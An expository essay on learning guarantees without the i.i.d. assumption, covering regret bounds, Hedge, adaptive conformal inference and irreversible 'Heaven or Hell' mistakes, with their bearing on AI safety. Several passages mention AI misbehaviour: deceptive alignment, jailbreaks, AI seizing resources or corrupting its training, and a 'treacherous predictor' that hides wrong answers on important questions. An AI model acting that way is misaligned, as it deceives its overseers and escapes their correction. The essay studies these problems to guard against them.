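# Learning guarantees without the i.i.d. assumption, and what they offer AI safety

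## The i.i.d. assumption and learning from an adversary's sequence

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. Its best-known theorems rest on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which says that every example, and every case the rule will face later, comes independently from the same fixed probability distribution. Under this assumption, a learner with enough data almost certainly ends up with a low average error.

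AI systems in use seldom satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, and theorists have long worked on guarantees that do not need it. In online learning, an adversary may choose the inputs one at a time, and the theorems compare the learner's total loss with that of the best rule in some class. Other frameworks let the learner ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation, or let it abstain by declining to predict or by taking an action known to be safe. Some researchers see these results as a step towards provable AI safety, while others think they do not address the hard part of the problem. Much of the dispute is about what each theorem assumes, so we begin with the ordinary guarantee and why it needs the i.i.d. assumption.

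### The ordinary guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. The learner has a hypothesis class, the set of prediction rules it chooses from, and this class contains N rules. It sees m labelled papayas and picks any rule that gets all m right. The proof needs one more assumption, realizability: some rule in the class is correct on every papaya. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule has an error rate on new papayas of at most

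(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

We call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule classifies one random papaya correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent papayas correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class has at most N bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them classifies all m examples correctly is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

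With 1,000 rules, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is (6.91 + 4.61)/10,000, or about 0.12%. The number of rules enters through a logarithm, so a million rules would raise the bound only to 0.18%. Realizability matters more. Without it, the learner is only guaranteed to come within ε of the error of the best rule in the class, however high that error is. For this case, MIT's course notes *Learnability and VC Dimension* give a data requirement that grows with 1/ε² instead of roughly 1/ε, so cutting ε to a tenth takes a hundred times the data.

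This argument uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. The proof can multiply the m probabilities together because the draws are independent, and the "error rate on new papayas" is defined only relative to the distribution that supplied the old ones.

The multiplication is the more robust of the two, at least for the simple learner above. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) lets an adversary inspect an i.i.d. training set and add points of its choosing, all with correct labels. A learner that picks any rule fitting the data keeps essentially its old guarantee, because a bad rule must still fit the original i.i.d. examples. Some more sophisticated algorithms do much worse. The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal on i.i.d. data, but here it can have an expected error of 1/4 on a very simple class, because its analysis relies on the examples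 being interchangeable.

No comparable repair exists when the new cases come from a different distribution. In an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, each training example comes from its own distribution, so the source drifts during training. The same bound holds for the average of those distributions, but it implies nothing about the next one. A rule that errs on 0.12% of the training distribution errs on every case if deployment consists only of that 0.12%.

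### How deployment breaks it

The i.i.d. assumption fails most plainly when the world differs from the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

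The drop arose partly because the networks used a shortcut, judging the chance of pneumonia by which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. When the researchers built training sets with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, scores rose at those hospitals but not at Indiana. Under the i.i.d. assumption there is nothing wrong with this shortcut, because it lowers the average error. Networks did significantly worse at other hospitals in only three of five comparisons, however, and the Indiana score of 0.815 is rough because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images.

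Inputs can also come from someone who wants the system to fail. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and users write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the refusal. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, classifies jailbreaks as an adversarial kind of distribution shift, alongside natural shifts like the one between hospitals. A low average error rate offers little protection against jailbreaks, because if a model wrongly complies with even 0.12% of harmful requests, an attacker who finds one of them can send it every time.

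The third problem is that the system's actions affect its later inputs. A car that steers slightly wide ends up closer to the kerb than the cars in its training data ever were, and must then act on views that those data barely contain. Theoretical work often assumes that this problem does not arise. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, list the usual assumptions: the agent's actions do not affect later inputs, no action has irreversible effects, or the environment resets after each episode.

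Broader training data would help with all of this, but Plaut doubts that it could be enough. Situations arise that did not exist at training time, and sometimes the data leave the right answer open. A coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear tabletops cannot infer whether breaking a vase is bad. Plaut also treats deceptive alignment, where an agent behaves well only while people supervise it, as a failure to generalize from supervised to unsupervised situations. The agenda does not attribute every failure to distribution shift. The exceptions include faults that were already present in training but that nobody caught, and harm that several agents can cause together while each behaves safely on its own.

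### What an average leaves out

Even without distribution shift, a low average error does not guarantee good worst-case performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on repeated attempts, the same five averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when they had several tries and any success counted, so they did not lack the ability to answer the questions.

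The researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so these error rates don't apply to everyday questions in general. The gap between the two ways of scoring is still informative, because an agent that needs 23 correct answers in a row, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, fails more often than it succeeds. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so someone who sends the model pictures faces a different error rate from someone who sends text, even though the model and its published average are the same.

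### Learning one round at a time

Online learning drops the distribution altogether. Nothing separates training from deployment either, since the learner's mistakes count from the start. The standard protocol runs for T rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The adversary picks an input.
2. The learner sees the input and predicts a label, or picks an action.
3. The adversary reveals the correct label.
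4. The learner suffers a loss, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and may change its rule before the next round.

An "adversary" is whatever produces the inputs, and it need not be a person or have any aims. The setup is attractive because a theorem that holds against every adversary holds for both drifting hospital data and jailbreaks.

When an adversary can choose the sequence, it is usually impossible to guarantee an absolute error rate, so the theorems bound regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some comparator, typically the best single rule in a class, over the same rounds. A learner has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinear regret), so that its average regret per round goes to zero. A typical case is regret of √T after T rounds, which means 100 more mistakes than the best rule after 10,000 rounds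 (1% of rounds) and 1,000 more after a million (0.1%). For a finite class, the Hedge algorithm achieves regret of about this order by taking a weighted vote among the rules and shrinking the weights of those that err.

In that example the total keeps rising while the average falls. This is fine for ordinary mistakes, but not for a catastrophe, which no later good performance can make up for. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

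Regret measures the learner's loss against the comparator's loss on the inputs that actually came up. If the learner's own mistakes led to a run of difficult inputs, the comparator is evaluated on those same inputs, so regret can stay low even though a better learner would never have encountered them.

A useful guarantee requires some limit on the labels. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for each label. Earlier labels then carry no information about the next one, and every learner is wrong half the time on average. Plaut and colleagues call the unconstrained problem hopeless for this reason. Measuring regret instead of errors doesn't solve the problem. If the comparator class contains every possible rule and the inputs are all different, some rule matches the coin tosses perfectly, and the learner's expected regret over T rounds is T/2. If the class has only 1,000 rules, regret can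 be small, but the best of those rules will still be wrong on roughly 48% of 10,000 rounds, so nearly matching it is of little use.

A useful guarantee therefore needs a class that is small enough to learn and contains a rule that does well. The simplest case is again realizability, where the adversary may choose any inputs but all the labels must agree with one rule in the class.

### How much the adversary knows

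Theorists distinguish adversaries by what they can react to. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes its choices before the first round, and an adaptive adversary as one that may base each choice on everything the learner has done so far. Seasonal change in a hospital's patients is more or less oblivious. An attacker who rewrites a jailbreak after every refusal is adaptive, and so is any environment that responds to the system's actions.

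Whether the adversary sees the clean points before choosing the extra ones can decide whether an algorithm works. Larsen and colleagues drove the near-optimal algorithm to an error of 1/4, but it recovers its full guarantee if the adversary must choose without seeing the clean points.

A smoothed adversary is weaker in another respect, because it chooses a distribution for each input instead of the exact input. The distribution must be spread out enough that no region of the input space gets more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution, for some number σ between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.01, a region that covers a millionth of the space gets a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The adversary may still adapt by picking a new distribution every round in response to the learner.

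### Threshold rules and the two dimensions

Threshold rules on the interval [0,1] are one of the simplest classes, and they show how much these distinctions matter. Each rule has a single number θ and labels an input x as 1 if x is at least θ and as 0 otherwise, like an alarm that goes off at or above a set temperature.

A class is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its VC dimension is finite, even if it contains infinitely many rules. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that its rules can label the set in every possible way. Thresholds shatter any one point strictly inside the interval, since θ can lie on either side of it. They shatter no pair, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0, so their VC dimension is 1. (The MIT notes give 2 for a similar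 class, whose rules can assign 1 to either side of the threshold.)

Thresholds are easy to learn this way. After 10,000 examples, the learner can place its threshold anywhere between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. It can then misjudge a new input only if that input falls in the gap between them, which would make it the closest of the 10,001 draws to the true threshold on one side or the other. The draws are interchangeable, so the chance of that is at most 2 in 10,001, or about 0.02%.

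Now let an adaptive adversary choose the inputs. It starts at 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals 0, which means that θ lies above 0.5. The next input is 0.75. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary reveals 1, and θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. In each round, the adversary picks the midpoint of the interval that could still contain θ and reveals the opposite of the learner's prediction. After 20 rounds, the learner has made 20 mistakes and the interval is about a millionth wide. Infinitely many thresholds still fit every label, so the labels are realizable and the best threshold in hindsight has made no mistakes.

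Predicting at random doesn't help the learner. The adversary can toss a coin for each label and move to the matching half, which makes any learner wrong half the time on average. It can toss all the coins before the first round, so even an oblivious adversary, which fixes its sequence in advance, can force an expected regret of T/2.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner under realizability. It is defined using trees with an input at every branching point, where the left branch means label 0 and the right branch means label 1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. Repeatedly halving [0,1] gives such a tree of any depth, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension,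 because a shattered set also yields such a tree, with the same input at every branching point on a level. As Plaut and colleagues report, sublinear regret against an unrestricted adversary is possible if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

An infinite class can pass this test. For example, over an infinite set of inputs, the class of rules that label exactly one input as 1 and all others as 0 has Littlestone dimension 1. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees the input labeled 1 makes at most one mistake, because that input identifies the rule.

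The trouble with thresholds arguably comes from treating numbers as infinitely precise. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that storing each number in 64 bits makes an infinite class finite. There are then at most 2^64 thresholds, and a learner that predicts with the majority of those not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so it makes at most 64 mistakes. That limit is small enough in practice for one threshold, but it grows in proportion to the number of stored parameters, so for a large model it would be too large to be useful.

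Another solution is to assume a smoothed adversary, which cannot choose the exact midpoint of a tiny interval. With σ = 0.01, once the interval of possible thresholds has shrunk to a length of one millionth, the next input lands inside it with probability at most one in ten thousand, and the learner already knows the answer everywhere else. Plaut and colleagues rely on a general theorem of this kind from 2024, which gives sublinear regret against smoothed adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension. Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on where the inputs come from. Next month's patients at a hospital plausibly form a spread-out distribution, even if it differs from last month's. The theorem does not cover someone who pastes in a jailbreak, because that person has chosen the exact input.

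## The case for regret guarantees when mistakes can be undone

A regret bound limits total regret over many rounds, which is sometimes enough. If no single decision matters much and the system keeps learning from feedback, the bound also limits the harm, whatever inputs arrive. The fullest version of this argument comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has a doctorate in learning theory and used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team.

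In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano wants to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet. Many safety proposals take the form "if we had a good predictor, we could build a safe system out of it", and nobody can check such a claim without defining a good predictor. His definition fixes a comparison class and requires the AI to do about as well as the best predictor in it. An i.i.d. guarantee would cover only new cases from the training distribution. Christiano finds such a guarantee almost impossible to use rigorously, because cases after training usually come from a different distribution. An online guarantee covers every sequence, and he thinks it is almost as easy to achieve as an i.i.d. one. He admits that it is crude and gives a rather poor description even of the algorithms designed to satisfy it.

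### Halving, when one rule is always right

The majority vote that learned a 64-bit threshold with at most 64 mistakes is an example of the halving algorithm. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) traces its use for mistake bounds to Littlestone's work of 1988. The algorithm needs a class of N rules and realizability:

1. The learner keeps a list of all rules that have agreed with every label so far.
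2. It predicts whatever the majority of the listed rules predict.
3. When the adversary reveals the label, the learner strikes off every rule that got it wrong.

Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list made it too, so removing them cuts the list by at least half. The correct rule always stays on the list, so after M mistakes the list has at least one rule and at most N/2^M, which means that M is at most log₂ N. With 1,000 rules the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million rules at most 19, however many rounds there are. This limit depends on the vote, because a learner that follows one surviving rule may eliminate only that rule with each mistake. For such a learner, *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives a limit of N − 1 mistakes, or 999 with 1,000 rules.

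The proof assumes that the input does not depend on the rule in use. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a construction in which it does, which we can picture as a bank screening loan applicants. The bank considers 1,000 rules, each of which accepts only people who hold a particular certificate, different for each rule. A qualified applicant will obtain any single certificate that gets them the loan, so every rule would work if the bank used it alone. But halving follows the majority of the rules, and 999 of them reject an applicant who holds any one certificate. The applicant therefore doesn't obtain one, and the bank wrongly rejects them. Since every rule would have been right on its own, halving eliminates none of them and makes the same mistake in every later round.

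Christiano draws a related distinction between two guarantees. One compares the system with its rivals on a fixed sequence of inputs and payoffs. The other, which is more demanding, accounts for the possibility that a different action would have changed how people score the system. He expects the fixed-sequence guarantee to be easier to obtain and more useful for controlling AI, but anyone making a proposal has to state which guarantee it relies on.

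### Hedge, when every rule is sometimes wrong

A single false label can make halving permanently discard the best rule, whereas Hedge only reduces that rule's weight. Hedge also randomizes its predictions, because an adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong in every round. If the class consists of "always 0" and "always 1", one of them is wrong in at most half of the T rounds, so the deterministic learner's regret is at least T/2.

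The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning set out the algorithm like this:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.
3. Once the losses are in, the learner multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

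Suppose there are three rules and η = 0.5. If two of them err in the first round, each of their weights falls to 0.61, and the chance of picking the third rises from 33% to 45%.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2) if η is √(8 ln N / T). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound in this form and credits it to Freund and Schapire. The proof follows the total weight of all the rules, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's expected total loss and L\* the total loss of the best rule.

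The total can never fall below the weight of the best rule alone, which ends at e^(−ηL\*). There is also an upper limit. Each round multiplies the total by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the rules, weighted by the learner's probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this average is at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). After T rounds the total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one, so taking logarithms and rearranging gives

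L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With a small η the learner is slow to drop bad rules, which makes the first term large. With a large η it overreacts to single losses, which makes the second term large. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

For 1,000 rules and a million rounds, η is about 0.0074, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by less than 1%. The bound is √(1,000,000 × 6.91 / 2), or about 1,860 more mistakes than the best rule makes, which is 0.19% of rounds. Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, Hedge can in principle handle enormous classes. About 10^75 rules can be written in exactly 250 bits, and the bound for all of them together is about 9,300, only five times the bound for 1,000 rules. Hedge could not store that many weights, so Christiano's argument needs practical algorithms that do about as well without considering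 every rule.

The bound compares the learner with the best single rule over the whole run, so the guarantee is weaker than "whatever inputs arrive" suggests. Suppose that in a run of a million rounds, rule A is right for the first half and wrong for the second, rule B does the opposite, and no other rule does better overall. Halfway through, A has made 500,000 fewer mistakes than B. Hedge keeps favouring A until B has almost caught up, in the last few hundred rounds, so it is wrong for almost the entire second half. Its regret is still small, because A and B also made 500,000 mistakes each. A regret bound therefore protects against a change in the inputs only if some rule in the class does well both before and after the change. Researchers have built variants for changing environments, including the modified Squint algorithm.

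### From mistakes to harm

We convert the bound on mistakes into a bound on harm by multiplying it by the largest harm one decision can do. If a bad decision costs at most $10, then 1,860 excess mistakes cost at most $18,600 over a million decisions, or about two cents per decision.

This only works if the learner trains on harm rather than the number of mistakes. Otherwise, the learner could make as many mistakes as the best rule but do far more harm, because its mistakes could all be severe and the best rule's all minor. The loss in Hedge's update should therefore be the harm, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total harm is then at most $18,600 more than the best rule's.

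The argument works only when the stakes of each decision are small. When the worst decision costs $10 million, the same formula allows $18.6 billion of excess harm. The bound would still hold if all the excess mistakes came in a row.

Christiano works out this condition in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes when no small set of decisions matters much and only average behaviour counts, over periods long enough for developers to gather new data and retrain the system many times. This rules out AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. When the inputs change in a low-stakes situation, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it before it does much damage.

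His formal version also covers actions that affect later inputs. Let V(t) be the expected value of the outcome if the AI's real outputs are used for the first t decisions and an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes the rest. V(0) is the value of having the aligned model from the start, and V(T) is the value people actually get. The shortfall V(0) − V(T) is the sum of the T one-step drops V(t−1) − V(t). Each drop is the value lost by using one real output instead of the aligned one, given good decisions afterwards. For the car that steers slightly wide, the drop is what a good driver would lose by having to recover from that position, and it is huge if no driver could recover.

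Christiano writes ρ for the largest difference one output can make, and k for the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from an output. The goal is for the system's total value over T decisions to come within a constant times ρk√T of the aligned model's. The shortfall can never exceed ρT, so even if the constant is 1, the target is meaningful over a million decisions only if k is below 1,000. A company that retrains its model every 10,000 decisions would get no meaningful guarantee over that period.

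If people could compute the value of every output exactly, ordinary training on those values would meet the goal, provided the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local minima). Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the case for them is an extrapolation from theorems about simpler learners. Christiano concedes that there is no proof for neural networks and offers a heuristic argument. He argues that failing to find the best network should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method must in any case show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He adds that the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory.

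Christiano chose the low-stakes case as a subproblem because it separates the search for a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters. He doesn't claim that advanced AI will be low-stakes, and he thinks that a low-stakes world could still go badly. Even if safeguards split every large change into thousands of small steps, things could gradually get worse if people did not understand the steps. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he gave two reasons why societies might be unable to take work back from AI systems. There may be no comparably efficient alternative, and by the time people notice a problem, the systems may control the means of changing course. In either case, ρ is no longer small. The same is true of the Heaven or Hell problem, where a single action is irreversible.

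### Competing with humans and with modified versions of oneself

The comparison class can go beyond simple rules to include every strategy a living human could carry out. *Online guarantees and AI control* calls an AI that predicts as well as the best of these strategies a superhuman predictor. Such an AI would also have to learn from few labels, because people who see billions of images with only a few thousand labeled will make use of the unlabeled ones.

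Even so, Christiano thinks this guarantee is probably too weak for most uses in AI control, because a system can make up for bad answers with good ones elsewhere. He imagines a predictor that is better than any human at some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it gets the detail right and loses a point each time it gives a completely wrong answer to an important question. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million predictions matter, and that the predictor gets right 4,000 trivial yes-or-no details that people can only guess, which puts it 2,000 points ahead. It can then get all 1,000 important predictions wrong and still have a higher total score than a human who gets them all right.

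Christiano's remedy is to define the comparison class in terms of the system itself, so that it contains every simple modification of the system. One such class is all the strategies people could carry out if they could consult the predictor. It includes the obvious strategy of using the predictor for trivia and human judgement for important questions, which beats the treacherous predictor by 1,000 points. Christiano calls the predictor's behaviour very unnatural and the remedy unsatisfying. Critics also object that the comparators themselves may be unsafe.

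Against 1,000 modifications over a million rounds, the Hedge bound allows 1,860 excess mistakes, so the learner could get all 1,000 important questions wrong and stay within it. A separate bound for those questions would be much tighter, since the same formula allows only 59 excess mistakes over 1,000 rounds. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) discusses guarantees of this type, which keep regret low within each of several groups of rounds at once. The learner must know which group a round belongs to before it predicts, so someone has to identify the important decisions in advance.

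Swap regret, an exact form of self-comparison, compares the learner with versions of itself that replace one prediction with another wherever it occurs. For example, one version might predict 0.5 whenever the learner predicted 0.4. Efficient algorithms achieve low swap regret. These replacements are much simpler than the modifications Christiano has in mind, because they depend only on the system's output and cannot involve asking for human judgement on an important question.

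### The need for feedback

Hedge's update uses the loss of every rule in every round, including the rules it did not follow. In prediction problems, all these losses are available because the next data point shows how each predictor would have done. If the system learns only how its own action turned out, it may have to try a good strategy before it can recognize that the strategy is good. Christiano says that regret then typically grows in proportion to the size of the class rather than its logarithm.

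People don't need to check every decision. If they check a random 1% and Hedge updates only on those, the guarantee for the checked rounds carries over to the rest in expectation, and the bound on total regret rises tenfold. In the example with 1,000 rules and a million rounds, the bound becomes about 18,600 excess mistakes, or 1.9% of rounds.

Christiano calls the need for some feedback an unavoidable limitation of online learning. Competing with humans reduces how much feedback a system needs, but not to zero. His example is a question-answering system trained only on questions whose answers people already know. It might learn to give the correct answer, or the answer its trainers would give. Both fit the training data, and no online guarantee favours one over the other on questions that people cannot answer. If developers can't produce examples that distinguish the two, they can't test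 for the difference either.

The same difficulty affects the low-stakes argument, because the true value of an output may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. Christiano therefore aims only to match the aligned model in expectation, given what one can know at the time.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Statisticians already use a practical relative of these methods. Conformal prediction takes an existing model and turns each prediction into a set of possible answers, such as a range of prices, which should contain the truth 90% of the time. The ordinary method chooses the size of the set from past examples. Its guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is slightly weaker than i.i.d. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this requirement by adjusting the sets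 after every round:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. A higher working value α(t) makes the next set smaller. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches the 10% target for any sequence because α(t) stays within fixed bounds. When α(t) is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and α(t) rises. When α(t) is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and α(t) falls. This keeps α(t) between −0.005 and 1.005. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses exceeds 10% of the rounds by (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ. If α(t) starts at 0.1, there can be at most 21 more misses than the target or 181 fewer. Over a million rounds, the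 miss rate is therefore within 0.02 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary chose the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility, where feedback arrives daily. A version with a fixed α(t) failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept its two-year coverage about as close to 90% as chance would allow. They show results for four stocks, which they picked because the fixed version failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

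The guarantee still covers only the average miss rate. An adversary could allow 1,800 hits in a row, which raises α(t) from 0.1 to 1 and shrinks the sets to almost nothing, and then cause 200 straight misses. The miss rate over those 2,000 rounds is exactly 10%. A useless method that lists every possible answer 90% of the time and none otherwise would also meet the target.

Adaptive conformal inference updates α(t) by a form of online gradient descent, a standard no-regret algorithm, but low regret alone does not guarantee the right miss rate. Ramalingam and colleagues show this with an example in which a learner sets a cutoff each day, and its prediction set contains the truth only if the cutoff is at least a certain value. That value alternates between 0.5 and 1, while the learner's cutoff alternates between 0.4 and 0.9, so its sets never contain the truth. Yet the learner has no regret,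 because its cutoff is off by only 0.1 each day and any fixed cutoff would be off by at least 0.25 on average. The proof for adaptive conformal inference relies on α(t) staying within limits, not on the regret bound.

The method also depends on accurate feedback. If half the misses go unreported, the method brings the reported miss rate to 10% but the true rate to 20%. Random reporting errors instead make the true rate lower than the reported one, because hits are far more common than misses, so most errors are hits reported as misses. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, found this in an image-classification test, where the prediction sets grew as the error rate rose. These larger sets rarely miss the correct label, but they do little to narrow down what is in the picture.

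### Uses with language models

Deployed language models violate exchangeability in several ways. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users who adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources that change, tools that create feedback loops, and model updates. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and found that the ordinary conformal guarantee became unreliable when only the sampling temperature (how random the output is) and the numerical precision of the weights changed.

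Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use a relative of Hedge to decide when a language model should answer "I don't know". The rules in the class are 1,000 confidence thresholds. In each round the learner picks one at random by weight, and the model answers only if its confidence, measured by how well several sampled answers agree, reaches the threshold. A thumbs up or down then updates the weights. If this feedback applied only to the chosen threshold, the regret bound would be about √1,000, or 32, times larger. But when the model answers, every threshold at or below its confidence score would also have let it answer, so the feedback applies to all of them, which removes the extra factor.

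In one simulation, GPT-5.4 answered questions from another model that played the user, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers given. After 15,000 rounds the error rate was about 11%, compared with about 19% when the model always answered. With 15,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the lowest error rate the theorem can guarantee is about 21%, which is no improvement on always answering. The learner also kept to a 20% target against a simulated user that saw its past decisions and chose questions to defeat it. At first this user asked only hard questions, and the learner responded by abstaining more.

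The distribution of errors is more worrying. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from two datasets in varying proportions, again with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 5% to 7% on the easier dataset and 16% to 21% on the harder one. When easy questions dominated, the overall rate stayed below the target, but someone who asked only hard questions would have received wrong answers at about twice the target rate.

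*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses the timing of errors in specialist models that a regulated organization runs on its own data, with a fixed error budget. Online conformal methods control only the long-run average error rate, so a bad first month could use up the budget. The paper's method bounds the error rate among the outputs the organization acts on. This bound holds at every point in time, with a margin that shrinks like 1/√n after n actions. If the constant factor is 1, the margin is still 10 percentage points after 100 actions.

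## Why irreversible mistakes break a regret guarantee

Halving and Hedge learn by making mistakes, which works only if the learner can still do better after a mistake. When a mistake can't be undone, even a very easy learning problem can become impossible.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and afterwards it cannot go back.

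Wang and Si (2026) calculate the regret from an irreversible mistake in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. The learner's first action leads permanently to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to Hell, which gives 0. The first step itself gives no reward. Action 1 leads to Heaven in world A, and action 2 does in world B. Over T steps, someone who knew the right action would collect T − 1, so a learner who takes action 1 with probability q has an expected regret of (1 − q)(T − 1) in world A and q(T − 1) in world B. These add up to T − 1, so the regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one world. Over a million steps that is about 500,000, and the average regret per step does not shrink as T grows. If only one of ten actions leads to Heaven, the same argument gives a regret of about 900,000 over a million steps.

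The learner in Heaven or Hell makes at most one mistake and immediately finds out which world it is in, but it can't use what it has learned because it visits the starting state only once. The problem is otherwise easy by the standards of the earlier theorems. The world follows fixed rules, no adversary reacts to the learner, and there are only two candidate policies, one of which is perfect. In the standard setting, halving would make at most one mistake in choosing between them, and Hedge's regret bound for a million rounds would be about 589.

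### How the standard assumptions remove the problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort approaches to the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups, based on whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. Most learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable, sometimes only implicitly, through the definition of regret.

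In standard online learning, each action affects only the loss of its own round. Without this condition, limiting losses to between 0 and 1 would not be enough. The rewards in Heaven or Hell also lie between 0 and 1, but the first action determines a million of them. Counting the total loss in the first round would not help, because the Hedge bound would then be a million times larger too.

Resets are another form of recoverability. Much of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, divides time into episodes and returns the agent to the start after each one. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent can try one action, lose at most 1,000 steps in Hell, and choose correctly from then on. This assumption fits a video game or a simulator, but not a surgical robot, which doesn't get a second attempt at the same operation.

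Without resets, theorists usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies this setting for Markov decision processes, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A process that meets the assumption is called "communicating". Its diameter D is the expected time the fastest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best algorithms have a regret of at most √(DSAT) after T steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

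This makes recoverability a matter of degree. Suppose Hell has an exit, and D is the average time needed to leave. With three states, two actions and a million steps, the regret bound is about 7,700 for D = 10 and 77,000 for D = 1,000. For D = 100,000 it is about 775,000, which is higher than the expected regret from tossing a coin in the original problem. So an exit helps only if the time needed to leave is short compared with the time over which we want the guarantee.

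The least obvious option is to measure regret from the agent's current state. Zamir and colleagues discuss γ-regret, which compares the agent's reward with what the best policy could earn from that state, giving less weight to later rewards. An agent can achieve sublinear γ-regret even if some states can't be reached from others. But an agent in Hell has no γ-regret from then on, because the best policy would also earn nothing there. γ-regret is still useful as a mathematical tool, because Zamir and colleagues show that in environments where every state stays reachable, low γ-regret also leads to low ordinary regret.

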